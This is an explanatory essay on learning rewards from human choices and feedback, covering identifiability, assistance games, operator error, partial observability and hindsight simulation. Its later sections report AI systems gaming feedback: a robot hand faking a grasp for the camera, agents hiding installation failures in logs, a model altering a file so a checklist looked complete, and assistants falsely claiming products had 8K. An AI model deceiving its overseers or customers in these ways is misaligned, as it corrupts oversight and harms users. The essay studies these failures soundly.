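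The program applies the rule in reverse to infer rewards from recorded choices. It gives each choice a penalty of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability of that choice under the current reward function, and changes the rewards to make the average penalty small. If the person picked four steps over five, a reward of −1 per step gives that choice a probability of 73% and a penalty of −ln 0.73, or 0.31. A reward of +1 per step lowers the probability to 27% and raises the penalty to 1.31, so the program moves away from that reward.

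### What perfect choices determine

Lang and colleagues restate a proof that the program could calculate the return of every trajectory, up to a constant added to all of them, if it had the exact probability that the person would pick each possible trajectory over each other one. This is possible because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. With β = 1, if the person picks *A* over *B* 73% of the time, the return of *A* is 1 higher than that of *B*. If the person picks *B* over *C* 88% of the time, the return of *B* is 2 higher than that of *C*. The returns could be 0, -1 and -3, or 10, 9 and 7. The constant does not affect which policy is best. A wrong guess about β is also harmless here, because it only multiplies all the differences by the same factor.

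In this ideal case, the operator's choices therefore fully determine the best policy. Even an operator who could never have written a reward function can give the agent everything it needs, without predicting what the robot would do.

A person's comparisons of whole trajectories do not fully determine the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what they leave open. One gap is reward shaping, which uses a number Φ for every state. If Φ is the same in every starting state, no comparison can reveal the shaping, but it also leaves the best policies unchanged. The other gap is more serious, because it concerns moves that cannot happen in the setting where the person made the comparisons. If a robot had no way onto a table during training, the learned reward for being on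 the table could be anything, and this could affect the robot's behavior if somebody later puts a stool next to the table.

Comparisons of segments can reveal more than comparisons of whole runs. If the person also compares single steps with each other and with doing nothing, their choices are enough to identify the reward of every possible move, including any shaping. This assumes the person judges a single step only by its reward, which people may not do.

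### Why mistakes carry information

A person who never errs gives the program less information than a Boltzmann-rational one. In Knox's car example, standing idle has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of -50. A flawless passenger would always choose standing idle over a crash, even if the crash counted as -100, so their choices show only the order of the outcomes. But whether the car should set off with a one-in-ten risk of crashing depends on the size of the penalty. A Boltzmann-rational passenger occasionally picks the crash, and does so less often the worse it is.

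In practice, this information is very hard to collect. With β = 0.1, the passenger would pick a crash at -50 over standing idle about once in 149 comparisons, and a crash at -100 about once in 22,000. Nobody will answer that many questions about crashes, and a single accidental answer would change the estimate. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results concern unlimited data and depend heavily on the exact form of the errors.

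It is more sensible to ask about the risk directly, for instance whether the passenger would rather stay at home or take a ride with a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between gambles determine the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, which is enough to find the best policy. But the passenger then has to weigh probabilities, which is much harder than saying that a crash is bad.

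### Learning from what people do

A program can also learn a reward function by watching a person act, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This method uses a similar model of the person, who is Boltzmann-rational and so takes better actions more often than worse ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that watching this behaviour can't distinguish between some reward functions. Two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes that keep the average reward of each action the same.

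If an unreliable lift takes its passenger to the first or second floor with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two floors average 2, and so do 0 and 4. A person who wants the first floor and one who wants the second will therefore use the lift equally often. If the lift is then repaired so that it always goes to the first floor, a robot that learned rewards of 0 and 4 for the first person will avoid a ride that person wants. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a robot's learned rewards can be wrong in almost any way for actions whose results have changed.

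Asking the person to choose directly between a ride that ended on the first floor and one that ended on the second would have settled the matter. Watching the person use lifts that work differently would also help, and Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Assistance games

Demonstrations and comparisons are narrow ways of conveying a goal. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee may explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, while the robot asks what a button does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a model, now known as an assistance game, in which both the person and the robot have a reason to behave this way.

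The players are a human and a robot. The game starts with a random draw of θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was to be drawn. In each round, both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants and providing it, without coming to want the same things for itself. For example, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch the coffee.

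In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly better. If the human does what is best for their own round, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, they get 1 in their own round. But the robot can learn to infer from this that the human values both about equally, and it then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in their own round and gains 4.1 in the robot's. Under the best joint strategy, the human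 makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

A human may thus do something that looks slightly wrong in order to teach the robot. A robot that assumes the human is always just trying to do the task as well as possible will misread such acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation, without human participants, in which a robot learned to navigate a grid with 500 randomly chosen goals. Demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than expert ones.

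### What the game takes for granted

In the assistance game, the human can by definition judge whether a goal is correct, because the human knows θ. The robot can at best become equally sure of it. The game excludes humans who are wrong about what they want or have not made up their minds. It also excludes preferences that change during the game, because θ is fixed. The rules include no reason why the human does not just tell the robot the value of θ. The human can communicate only through actions, and this restriction represents the difficulty of putting a goal into words.

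Knowing θ is not enough to teach it, either. The human makes one paperclip and one staple only because they know that the robot can make 50 of each. A human who thought the robot could make only one kind of item would see no reason to make one of each. They would make two staples, and the robot would produce 90 more. The human's beliefs about what the robot can do matter here, just as they do when an operator writes a goal.

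The designer still has to choose which values θ can take, how likely each is, and how θ translates into rewards. In the example, θ describes only the balance between paperclips and staples. If the human cared most about saving wire, no value of θ would express that, so nothing the human did could teach it to the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Wiener's warning and conclude that designers should build machines that provably learn the right purpose over time, rather than give them a specific one. Under this proposal, designers are responsible for the assumptions by which the machine learns its purpose instead of the purpose itself. One of those assumptions is a rule that connects what people want with what they do.

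### One act, opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much a robot could learn without such a rule. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors, and turns *R* into a policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The robot sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

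Take a man who drinks coffee every morning. At least three explanations fit:

- He wants coffee and is fully rational. *R* gives 1 to drinking coffee and 0 to leaving it, and *p* picks the action with the highest reward.
- He dislikes coffee and is fully anti-rational. *R* gives -1 to drinking coffee and 0 to leaving it, and *p* picks the action with the lowest reward.
- He wants nothing. *R* is 0 everywhere, and *p* makes him drink coffee whatever *R* is.

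The same construction works for everything he does in every situation. All three explanations fit his behaviour perfectly, so more observation cannot show which is correct. In this respect, the problem is worse than the one with the lift, where watching people in other environments would help. Even if the robot knows the man's whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, it cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the robot then does for him, some reward function that fits his behaviour makes the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

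Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (*p*, *R*). Any program that produces a pair can also produce the policy by applying *p* to *R*. Given the policy, the three explanations above each need only a few more lines, so they are all close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a sensible explanation is hardly any simpler than its reversed version.

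The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, affects what someone will pay for wine or chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture, and their results hold only for programming languages whose basic operations are short. The point about opposites is the most damaging, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

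The same ambiguity affects comparisons. With β = 1 and returns of -4 and -5, a person picks the four-step run over the five-step run 73% of the time. With β = -1 and returns of 4 and 5, the probability is also 73%, but this person likes long runs and tends to pick the one they like less. An agent that accepted the second interpretation would wander around the grid for as long as it could. Learning from comparisons avoids this only because the designer specifies that β is positive.

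### Assumptions about error and their cost

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which they did not get from observation alone. A machine could use these assumptions too. One modest assumption, that people choose what they want more often than what they don't, rules out the explanation that the man drinks coffee because he hates it.

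This reply works against the extreme cases, which few people would have taken seriously anyway, but it is less effective when both readings are believable. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a woman playing poker against Bob has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She acts rationally in both stories, but her goals are opposite. Because the stories also differ in how she estimates Bob's cards, we cannot tell which is true from the assumption that people choose what they want.

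An observer could learn more about what a card player wants by also watching how she plays when she knows her opponent's cards. But that requires further assumptions, such as that she wants the same thing in both games. Asking her what she wants also requires assumptions, because her answer is another act that the observer has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

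A designer who makes stronger assumptions gets a more definite answer but risks a wrong one. The Boltzmann-rational formula assumes that errors are random and cancel out over many choices, but many human errors are systematic. If a person regularly gives in to temptation, the repeated lapses look like a preference, and more data makes the program more confident in the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention methods that model particular biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead, and a method that starts from random error and adjusts the planner to fit a person's behaviour. These methods cover only the errors their designers allowed for.

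To interpret the operator's choices, someone has to judge how the operator errs, and the choices alone can't show whether that judgement is right. The operator is not obviously the best person to make it, since people are partly blind to their own biases.

### Means that look like ends

A learner can also misread a person who makes no error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* begins with someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case an assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

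The standard method assumes that a person compares two segments only by the rewards within them. The paper uses a different model, in which the person also considers where each segment ends. They compare

*r*(*s*₀) + … + *r*(*s*_{T−1}) + *V*(*s*_T)

where *r* is the reward for a state and *V*(*s*_T) is the value of the last state, meaning how much reward the person expects to follow from it, relative to the average. The choices are again Boltzmann-rational. If the segments are single steps from the same state, the rewards before the last state are equal and cancel out. The person's choices then depend only on the values of the states they lead to. The paper proves that a standard learner with enough of these comparisons learns *V*, apart from a constant, and takes it for *r*.

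The paper's three-state example shows how much this matters. The agent again earns 0 while it waits in the common state and −1 in the intermediate state on the way to the final one. If the final reward is 25, the average wait is ten steps, and the agent always moves on when it can, a cycle averages 12 steps and earns 25 − 1 = 24, or 2 per step.

If the value of the common state is set to 0, the other values follow from this average of 2 per step. An agent in the final state receives 25, which is 23 above the average, and returns to the common state, so the final state has value 23. An agent in the intermediate state receives −1, which is 3 below the average, and moves to the final state, so the intermediate state has value 23 − 3 = 20.

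| State | True reward | Value, which the learner takes for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | -1 | 20 |
| Final | 25 | 23 |

A person who compares the agent entering the intermediate state with the agent staying in the common one will correctly prefer entering almost every time. But under the learned rewards, an agent collects 20 per step by staying in the intermediate state forever, and only about 3.6 per step by completing the cycle (20 + 23 over 12 steps). The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, which is the worst policy under the true rewards.

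With longer segments, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure. If the mixture is 80% true reward and 20% value, the learned rewards for the three states are 0, 3.2 and 24.6. Staying in the intermediate state then earns 3.2 per step, more than the average of about 2.3 from the full cycle. With these numbers, the best policy under the learned reward changes once value makes up more than about 15% of the mixture. The paper proves that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

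Comparing complete runs would avoid the problem, since people who know that nothing follows have nothing to anticipate. This is possible for a short game but not for a task that lasts months. Using complete runs also conflicts with the earlier result about segments. Single-step comparisons reveal the most about the reward function if people judge only the immediate reward, but they completely mislead the learner if people look ahead.

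### Where the confusion does harm

According to the paper, a task is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and getting the key ends the level. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded being nearly at the goal.

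The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist that learns from choices between transcripts of therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that learned to value the first minute of resistance for its own sake might ask for it again and again and never cure the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

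The theorems cover only the three-state example, and the paper concedes that a real learned reward will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The therapist is hypothetical, but the ladder case did happen, and anyone who watched that agent for a minute could tell that something was wrong. An operator who saw the result would have noticed the mistake, even though their own choices had caused it. As the paper notes, a company that noticed such a therapist would correct it, but the AI might then find another means that also needs correcting.

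### An elf near the edge

The value a person gives to a state depends on what they think will follow from it. If they are wrong about that, their feedback can be wrong even when they see the whole plan. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether people's understanding of a task changes their feedback when the goal stays the same.

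The 211 participants, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf called Elfie. She had to reach a cookie on a grid of 72 cells without falling into any of the 12 to 25 holes. Participants saw the whole map and every planned route but never saw Elfie follow one, so nothing they watched could change their beliefs.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a landscape of dry grass or ice and, separately, to one of two messages about the ground. One message described it as stable, with completely safe edges, and the other as extremely slippery and sloping towards the holes. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback. They picked one of two routes, dragged parts of a planned route to a better place, and put obstacles in Elfie's way to make her plan again.

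To score the feedback, the researchers computed the best routes for stable ground and for slippery ground, where each cell next to a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping. They then measured which set the participant's routes resembled more closely.

The messages changed both the risk ratings and the feedback. The researchers estimate that, by changing the ratings, the messages shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The messages shifted feedback by a further 0.48 on grass and 0.66 on ice independently of the ratings. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback.

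The evidence that the messages changed the feedback is strong, because the researchers assigned the messages at random. The evidence on how the messages did this is weaker, because the ratings were not randomly assigned. The part of the effect that the ratings don't explain may reflect beliefs that a single question missed. It may also come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the researchers tried to prevent this by wording the messages as descriptions instead of commands. The study found no significant difference between the kinds of feedback. This doesn't support the hope that switching from choices to corrections would solve the problem, though it also doesn't establish that the messages affect all kinds equally.

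Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on the feedback, but one could infer the wrong goal from it. Suppose the ground is stable, a route past three edge cells takes 8 steps, and a detour takes 14. A participant who thinks the ground is slippery expects Elfie to fall about 70% of the time on the short route (1 − (2/3)³), so they choose the detour. A standard learner models the ground as stable and treats the participant as knowing this too. With a reward of -1 per step and β = 1, it would predict that a person who only wants the cookie chooses the detour about once in 400 times. After a few such choices, it will infer that the participant dislikes edges or enjoys long walks. An agent with that goal would keep taking detours even after everyone had learned that the ground was safe.

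The experiment used a simple grid and blunt messages, and real misunderstandings may be subtler. A participant who saw finished runs could also have judged them by whether Elfie fell, and relied less on beliefs about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always be enough. A cautious operator may stop Elfie every time she approaches an edge and so never find out that it is safe. Meanwhile, the learner treats each intervention as more evidence that the operator wants her to keep away.

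## What feedback reveals when the operator sees only part

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people's preference was correct, since they wanted a grasp and chose the clips that seemed to show one.

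OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also reports that the same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which one person made in less than an hour. A viewer can see from a video whether a robot has turned over, but can't easily see how far a hand is from an object behind it. The researchers solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

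### A diamond on a screen

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from theft. The AI's predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the building carries out a given plan, and its planner searches for plans whose forecasts look good to people.

The planner may find a plan that keeps thieves out, or one that puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* uses the second case in its summary of the problem. With the screen in place, the forecast video is the same whether or not somebody takes the diamond, so an operator who judges by the video will approve both plans.

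More cameras make the deception harder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original report, describes in a later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, what it takes for a diamond to appear to stay in the vault. Cameras at different angles must show consistent views of it, and its position and shape in the images must remain about the same over time. But the operator will still approve a plan that produces all those images, whatever happens to the diamond.

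In the diamond example, unlike the robot hand example, the information the operator needs is somewhere inside the AI, because the predictor has to take the screen into account to forecast the video correctly. Christiano and his co-authors call the problem of getting the AI to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a mathematical model. Their operator is Boltzmann-rational, as in the ideal case where the operator sees everything, but compares what they believe happened instead of what did happen. Let *O*(*A*) be what the operator sees of trajectory *A*, and let *B*(*A*′ | *O*(*A*)) be the probability they then give to trajectory *A*′. If *G* is the true return, the operator scores *A* at

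*G*_obs(*A*) = Σ *B*(*A*′ | *O*(*A*)) *G*(*A*′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories *A*′. The score is the average return of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the operator thinks each possibility is. An operator who sees everything gives a probability of 1 to the true trajectory, and the score equals the return.

A standard learning program assumes that the operator sees everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, such a program infers *G*_obs instead of *G*, apart from a constant. (The proof requires that a given state always looks the same to the operator.) The agent then learns the policy whose runs look best to the operator on average.

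### A clean log

In one example, an agent has to install the programming language Python and then, if it is worthwhile, a package called NumPy. The operator sees only a log file. By default, a NumPy installation writes to the log only if it fails. With "verbose" settings it also records success, but in a long output that the operator would rather not read.

Suppose Python is already installed and an attempt to install NumPy succeeds half the time. A quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, a failure -1 and stopping without an attempt 0. A clean log, which mentions only Python, can come from a quiet success or from no attempt. An operator who believes with probability 0.9 that a clean log means success scores it at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. A more suspicious operator, who puts that probability at 0.1, scores it at only 0.5.

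| What the agent does after installing Python | True average return | Average score if the operator trusts a clean log (0.9) | Average score if the operator distrusts it (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries a quiet installation | 2 | 1.75 | -0.25 |
| Tries a verbose installation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The quiet installation is the best of the three options, but the trusting operator's feedback teaches the agent to stop, because stopping always produces a clean log and a quiet installation produces one only half the time. The suspicious operator's feedback teaches it to use the verbose settings. The lesson changes when the operator assigns a probability of 0.3 to a clean log meaning success, because a clean log then scores 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, the same as a verbose attempt. No belief about clean logs makes the feedback teach the quiet installation, because the best log it can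 produce is a clean one, which the agent can always get by doing nothing.

The trusting operator's belief could have been reasonable. If the agent had always tried the quiet installation, every clean log would have meant success, and 0.9 would have been slightly too low. Training makes the belief false because it changes the agent's behavior but not the operator's belief. Lang and colleagues note that an operator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct scores on average, even without looking at anything, but they call this case unrealistic.

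### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any trajectory, the operator's overestimate is the amount by which the score exceeds the true return, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimate is the amount by which the score falls short, or 0. Averaging these over the runs that a policy produces gives two numbers for each policy, and Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

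- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimate than the reference and also gets a higher average score from the operator.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimate than the reference but also a lower true return.

The agent that stops after installing Python shows deceptive inflation relative to the quiet installation. The operator overestimates it by 4.5 on average, compared with 0 for the quiet installation, and its score is higher. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent here. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and an agent that simply collects reward can meet it.

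The agent that uses verbose settings for a suspicious operator is an example of overjustification. The operator would have underrated the quiet installation by 2.25 on average but does not underrate the verbose one, so the verbose settings give them a more accurate picture. However, those settings also lower the true return by half a point. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the adviser could have used the rest to discuss what to do next.

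Their main theorem connects both faults to training. If one policy is best by the true return but not by the operator's scores, and a second is best by the scores but not by the true return, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

For any policy, the average score minus the true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the score and lowers the true return, so this difference grows. It can grow only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls. A rise in the overestimate, together with the higher score, is deceptive inflation, and a fall in the underestimate, together with the lower return, is overjustification. With the trusting operator, moving from a quiet installation to stopping lowers the true return from 2 to 0 and raises the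 score from 1.75 to 4.5. The overestimate rises from 0 to 4.5 and the underestimate falls from 0.25 to 0, so this agent shows both faults.

The theorem does not quantify how much is lost, and it assumes unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation. An operator also cannot use it to diagnose an agent from the errors in their own scores. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the operator overrates the best policy, and others in which the operator underrates a suboptimal one.

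In experiments with simulated judges, agents have learned bad behaviour that the judge could not see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* mentions an experiment in which the judge could not see whether the agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to go to the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the judge's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete.

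### Why suspicion is not enough

An operator who has been fooled might decide to assume the worst about every gap in the log. Another example from Lang and colleagues shows when this works and what its downside is. The agent installs the drivers for a graphics card, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the card for calculation. Success is worth 10 points and a visible failure -5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, but a failure hidden this way is worth -6 because the operator dislikes the concealment. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

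Suppose half of all attempts succeed. An agent that logs its errors has an average return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3.5, and one that hides them has 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = 3. An operator who considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely scores it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This operator gives the agent that hides errors an average score of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 and the agent that logs them 3.5, so the feedback teaches the agent to hide its failures.

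The agent scores better by logging honestly only if the operator thinks a silent log is worse than an admitted failure. For that, the operator must put the probability of a cover-up above 5/6, or about 83%. Below that threshold, the agent has a reason to attempt one.

Suspicion this strong leads the agent to the wrong policy when the installation is unlikely to succeed. If only one attempt in ten works, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But an operator with a suspicion of 0.9 scores the resulting silent log at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An attempt with full logging has an average return of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the operator scores it accurately. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would make the operator suspect a hidden attempt. When the chance of success is above 0 but below one in three, no level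 of suspicion leads the standard method to the right policy.

Lang and colleagues confirmed these calculations by training reward functions on a simulated operator's choices. The agent's behaviour changed exactly where predicted in the CUDA example, and differed from the prediction in only four of the cases they tried in the NumPy example. The experiments test the mathematics, not how people read logs. Real people do not follow the Boltzmann-rational rule, and Lang and colleagues call it an optimistic assumption because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

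### When feedback still fixes the return

Part of the failure comes from the learner's false assumption that the operator sees everything. Suppose instead that the learner is given the exact *B*, which specifies what the operator believes on seeing each possible log. It can then search for a return function that would explain the operator's scores, given those beliefs.

In the NumPy example, this is enough to recover the correct returns, even though the operator can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. The learner can piece the answer together from logs that leave no doubt:

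1. An attempt to install NumPy before Python always fails, and the failure appears in the log. The operator's choices between this run and one that does nothing show that a failure costs 1.
2. The operator's choices also reveal the return of a run that installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. Adding 1 to it gives the return of installing Python and stopping.
3. The operator scores a clean log 4.5 higher than that. The learner knows that they believe it means success with probability 0.9, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

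The last step depends heavily on the belief. A learner that put it at 0.5 instead of 0.9 would conclude that a quiet success is worth 9. Small errors matter less, and a learner that put it at 0.88 would get about 5.1. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever exact knowledge of the belief would determine the returns, a small error in the learner's estimate of it causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

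In the CUDA example, by contrast, no amount of feedback can determine the returns. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had told the computer to discard error messages, because there were no errors to discard. Suppose the operator thinks these two kinds of success are equally likely, and each is truly worth 10. If success with errors discarded were worth 12 and ordinary success 8, the average would still be 10, and the operator would make the same choices. But the best policy would change. With a 50% chance of success, discarding errors would have an average return of 1 + 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 6 = 4, and ordinary logging only 1 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

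Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Two return functions lead to the same choices exactly when their difference, apart from a constant, averages to 0 under the operator's beliefs for every observation. They use "ambiguity" to mean the set of such differences that some reward function could produce. In the NumPy example, this restriction lets the learner carry the penalty for a failure over from one run to another. Unlike the gap left by reward shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

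Lang and colleagues tested learners that knew the simulated operator's beliefs in four settings where the standard learner had failed. The learners found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a CUDA case, the ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding its errors. One of the three successes was also a CUDA case with some ambiguity left, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They add that a learner can do worse with this method than by ignoring the problem, since some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than *G*_obs does.

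What feedback reveals depends on how the operator's view is limited. If the view is only noisy, so that each run has its own typical pattern of observations, feedback from an operator who reasons correctly about the noise determines the returns, even if the learner doesn't know what the operator saw each time. The lasting ambiguity comes from different runs that look exactly alike to the operator.

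### Modelling what the operator believes

Nobody could write down the probability that a real operator gives to every possible trajectory, and people don't hold beliefs of that kind. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Patrick Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". If λᵢ(*A*) is the extent to which feature *i* is really present in trajectory *A*, and *r*ᵢ is how much the operator values it, the return is

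*G*(*A*) = Σ λᵢ(*A*) *r*ᵢ

The operator, however, reacts to an observation *o*, and to the extent εᵢ(*o*) to which they believe each feature to be present. Their score is

*G*_obs(*o*) = Σ εᵢ(*o*) *r*ᵢ

Suppose an evaluator watches a clip of the robot hand hovering in front of the ball, believes the hand is holding it, and gives the clip 5 points. A standard learning algorithm assigns those points to hovering. An algorithm that correctly models the evaluator's belief assigns them to holding the ball and gives hovering none, so later training no longer rewards hovering.

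This also covers operators who see everything but still can't judge it. An operator may see every line of a mathematical proof and wrongly believe it is correct. Their approval then shows that they value correct proofs.

The method works only if the learner knows everything about the operator's judgement except the values *r*ᵢ. It needs the list of features the operator thinks in, the true extent of each feature in every trajectory, and how much of each feature the operator believes is present after every observation. The operator's beliefs must also vary enough for the learner to work out each feature's value separately. Suppose evaluators also care whether the hand lifts the ball, and that in every clip they believe either that it grasps and lifts the ball or that it does neither. Five points for a grasp with a lift could mean 5 for the grasp and 0 for the lift, or the reverse, so the learner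 can't tell what a grasp without a lift is worth. One clip in which the evaluators believe they see such a grasp would settle the question, even if they were mistaken. In this framework, the learner can infer values from false beliefs as well as from true ones, provided it knows what the operator believes.

Lang and Forré concede that no one has even a list of the features people use. They prove that a substitute for the true model is good enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if the beliefs in it vary enough to remove the ambiguity. They suggest building substitutes from large pre-trained AI models, whose internal representations may contain, in some form, the features people care about. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiment.

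The proposed method could identify what the operator values even when the operator is wrong about what happened, but it can't establish what happened. In a simulation, the program's state shows whether the ball is in the hand. But if the operator can't check a proof, something else has to establish whether it is correct before the learner can reward correct proofs.

Lang and colleagues mention two ways to improve what the operator knows instead of modelling what they don't know. One is to combine many quick judgements of partial views with a few thorough judgements of complete runs. The white lines in the robot's scene were a simple improvement of this sort. The other is to let the operator question the system about what it did, which raises the same problem as the diamond example. According to ARC, the main difficulty is translating between the AI's model of the world and a person's. ARC's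 *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that for every training method considered so far, its researchers could describe a case in which the AI would answer a plain question wrongly despite having the information. The post also says that such cases may never arise in practice, but an operator can't tell from the answers alone whether they have.

### Consequences that come after the rating

Sometimes the operator can't see an outcome because it hasn't happened yet. A customer who asks a shopping assistant about televisions usually rates the conversation before the television arrives. The rating therefore depends on the customer's forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's answers shape that forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. The customer decides what to buy, a simulator works out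 what happens, and the customer or another evaluator gives feedback after seeing the result.

In the marketplace, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant can see the table of features. The customer requires a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buying nothing has a value of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a value of -1. The value of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,800 when a suitable television costs $1,000 gets 0.56.

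Liang and colleagues trained small open-weight language models as assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. When it chose before seeing the outcomes, one assistant reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, while its average value to the customer fell to -0.71. In one conversation, an assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did. When the larger model saw the simulated outcomes before choosing, the assistant's satisfaction rating was 0.41 but its average value was 0.18, so someone who compared the two assistants by their ratings would have picked the one that harmed its customers.

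A study with 200 people tested two trained assistants. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and they received answers the assistants had generated beforehand. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Value to the customer | Regret rate |
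|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | -0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

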